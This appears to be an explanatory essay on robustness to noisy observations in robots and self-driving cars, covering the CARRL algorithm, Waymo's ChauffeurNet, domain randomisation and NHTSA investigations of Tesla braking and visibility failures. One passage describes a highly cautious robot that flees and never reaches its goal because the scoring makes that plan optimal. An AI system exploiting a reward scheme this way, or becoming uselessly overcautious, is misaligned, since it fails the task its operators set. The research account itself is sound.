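An agent can also prepare for noise without training on it. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents an algorithm called CARRL, which a developer adds to an agent that has already trained on accurate observations. The agent's network estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward that should follow. CARRL assumes that the true situation s may differ from the observed one by up to ε, and chooses

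the action a that maximises min over s of Q(s, a)

where Q is the network's estimate of the value.

Suppose a robot observes a pedestrian two metres to its right. Going straight on is worth 0.9 if the observation is correct but −0.25 if the pedestrian is half a metre closer, while swerving is worth 0.7 in both cases. The robot goes straight on if it assumes no observation error (ε = 0), but if it allows for an error of up to half a metre (ε = 0.5), it swerves because swerving has the higher worst-case value. Calculating each action's exact worst-case value would take too long for a moving robot, so CARRL passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers and obtains a guaranteed lower limit on that value. In the collision-avoidance task, this raised the computing time per decision from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds.

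A moderate ε worked well. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, its average fell from 200 steps to 105 when an adversary altered the observations by 0.075. With ε = 0.1, CARRL restored the average to 200. In the computer game Pong, an adversary moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels, which made the agent place its paddle too low. CARRL scored highest when ε roughly matched the actual shift, and assuming more noise than that made it play worse.

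In the collision-avoidance task, the robot became more cautious as ε rose. At first it kept a sensible distance from the other agent and had fewer collisions, but above an ε of about 0.2, its average reward dropped sharply. At ε = 2, in a scene with perfectly accurate observations, it ran away and never reached its goal. In IEEE Spectrum's *To Learn To Deal With Uncertainty, This AI Plays Pong*, Michael Everett, who helped develop the algorithm, says there is "a limit to how 'skeptical' the algorithm can be".

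The scoring partly explains this. A collision carries a penalty of 0.25 and never reaching the goal carries none, so fleeing is the best plan for a robot that predicts a likely collision wherever it goes. The researchers also point to distribution shift. A very cautious robot moves into positions that are rare in its training data, where its value estimates are unreliable.

The developer has to choose ε, and the right value depends on how wrong the observations are. For a sensor with a known Gaussian error, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests twice the standard deviation, which covers about 95% of errors. A manufacturer can provide this number for conditions it has tested, but not for unforeseen ones. The landing drone's planner multiplied its predicted standard deviation by a constant, which also had to be chosen.

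CARRL had some success with unfamiliar behaviour. When another agent deliberately tried to hit the robot, the robot collided less often if it assumed some error in that agent's position, because it left more room. This worked even though the observations were accurate and the algorithm was not designed for hostile agents. By contrast, the robot that relied on disagreement between networks did not become more uncertain around uncooperative obstacles. A fixed safety margin works without the robot having to detect that something is new, but the robot also keeps that margin in familiar situations, where it may not need it.

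### Noise that teaches recovery

Noise in training can also make a vehicle safer without making its network's predictions less certain. A network that learns to drive by imitating people is trained mostly on good driving. If the vehicle drifts half a metre from the centre of the lane, the training data hardly covers its new position, so the network's next mistake may be larger.

Researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, addressed this in 2018 with ChauffeurNet, a network that imitates human drivers. They found that even 30 million examples of ordinary driving were not enough, so they altered some of the recorded paths to put the car out of position and trained the network to steer back to the original path. They also penalised it for collisions and for leaving the road. As in the detectors that learn to repair disturbed boxes, the input is noisy but the correct answer is definite.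 The network learns to recover from a mistake, but this training does not teach it to slow down or report that it is unsure.

Domain randomisation adds noise to a whole simulated world. The developer trains a robot in many versions of the simulator, with random friction, weights, lighting and textures, in the hope that the real world will resemble one of them. Critics often object that this makes the robot overly conservative, because a single policy (its rule for choosing actions) has to work in every version.

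A car that must be able to stop within 40 metres can drive at 90 km/h on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, but at only 45 km/h if the coefficient is 0.2. If the simulator varies friction between these values and the car cannot tell what the friction is, a policy that avoids every crash must drive at 45 km/h everywhere, even on dry roads. If the real road is icier than any in the simulator, with a coefficient of 0.1, the car will still drive at 45 km/h and need 80 metres to stop. A policy that estimated friction from recent wheel slip could drive faster on dry roads, but it would need reliable estimates on ice to be safe there.

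### Needless braking and unnoticed glare

These experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and most took place in simulators. More recent evidence from real traffic comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has investigated Tesla cars for both braking excessively and failing to detect loss of visibility. The investigations provide examples of each kind of error on the road, but they do not show whether noisy training played any part.

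NHTSA began investigating "phantom braking" in February 2022. Its opening notice reported 354 complaints in nine months, but its closing notice puts that figure at 314. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It reports 1,182 complaints to the agency and a total of 25,900 incidents, or about one for every 27 cars. Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers reported that this happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road.

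NHTSA found no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this did not rule out a defect. In these cases, needless braking did much less harm than a collision would have, as the cost rule assumes, but it was common enough to lead to a four-year investigation.

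The opposite error has been more serious. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (18 March 2026) covers crashes involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla gave it a second system to detect when visibility is too poor for them. Such a fallback should protect a car when its detector fails. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this second system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne particles, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. The report lists nine incidents, one of them fatal.

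In its answers, Tesla disclosed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, according to NHTSA, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The car therefore had neither a box around the obstacle nor a warning that boxes might be missing. Tesla began developing an update to its detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. From its own analysis, Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. It has also claimed that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the glare problem.

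These concerns come from an investigation in which NHTSA has not yet found a defect. It has moved to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis of an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and will examine six more incidents and the updated system. It believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

Both investigations point to Tesla's change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA noted that some of the data on needless braking matched the timing of this change, and the system for detecting poor visibility dates from the same transition. Making a camera-only car quicker to brake might have prevented some of the crashes in glare, but it would probably also have made the car brake for more shadows. Adding a second kind of sensor, such as radar, could reduce both errors, because radar doesn't depend on light and shadows don't reflect its signal as vehicles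 do.

A warning also helps only if the driver can respond to it. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a crash on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that the system was on. If his account is accurate, a cautious system would have had to slow the car by itself, because asking him for help would not have been enough.
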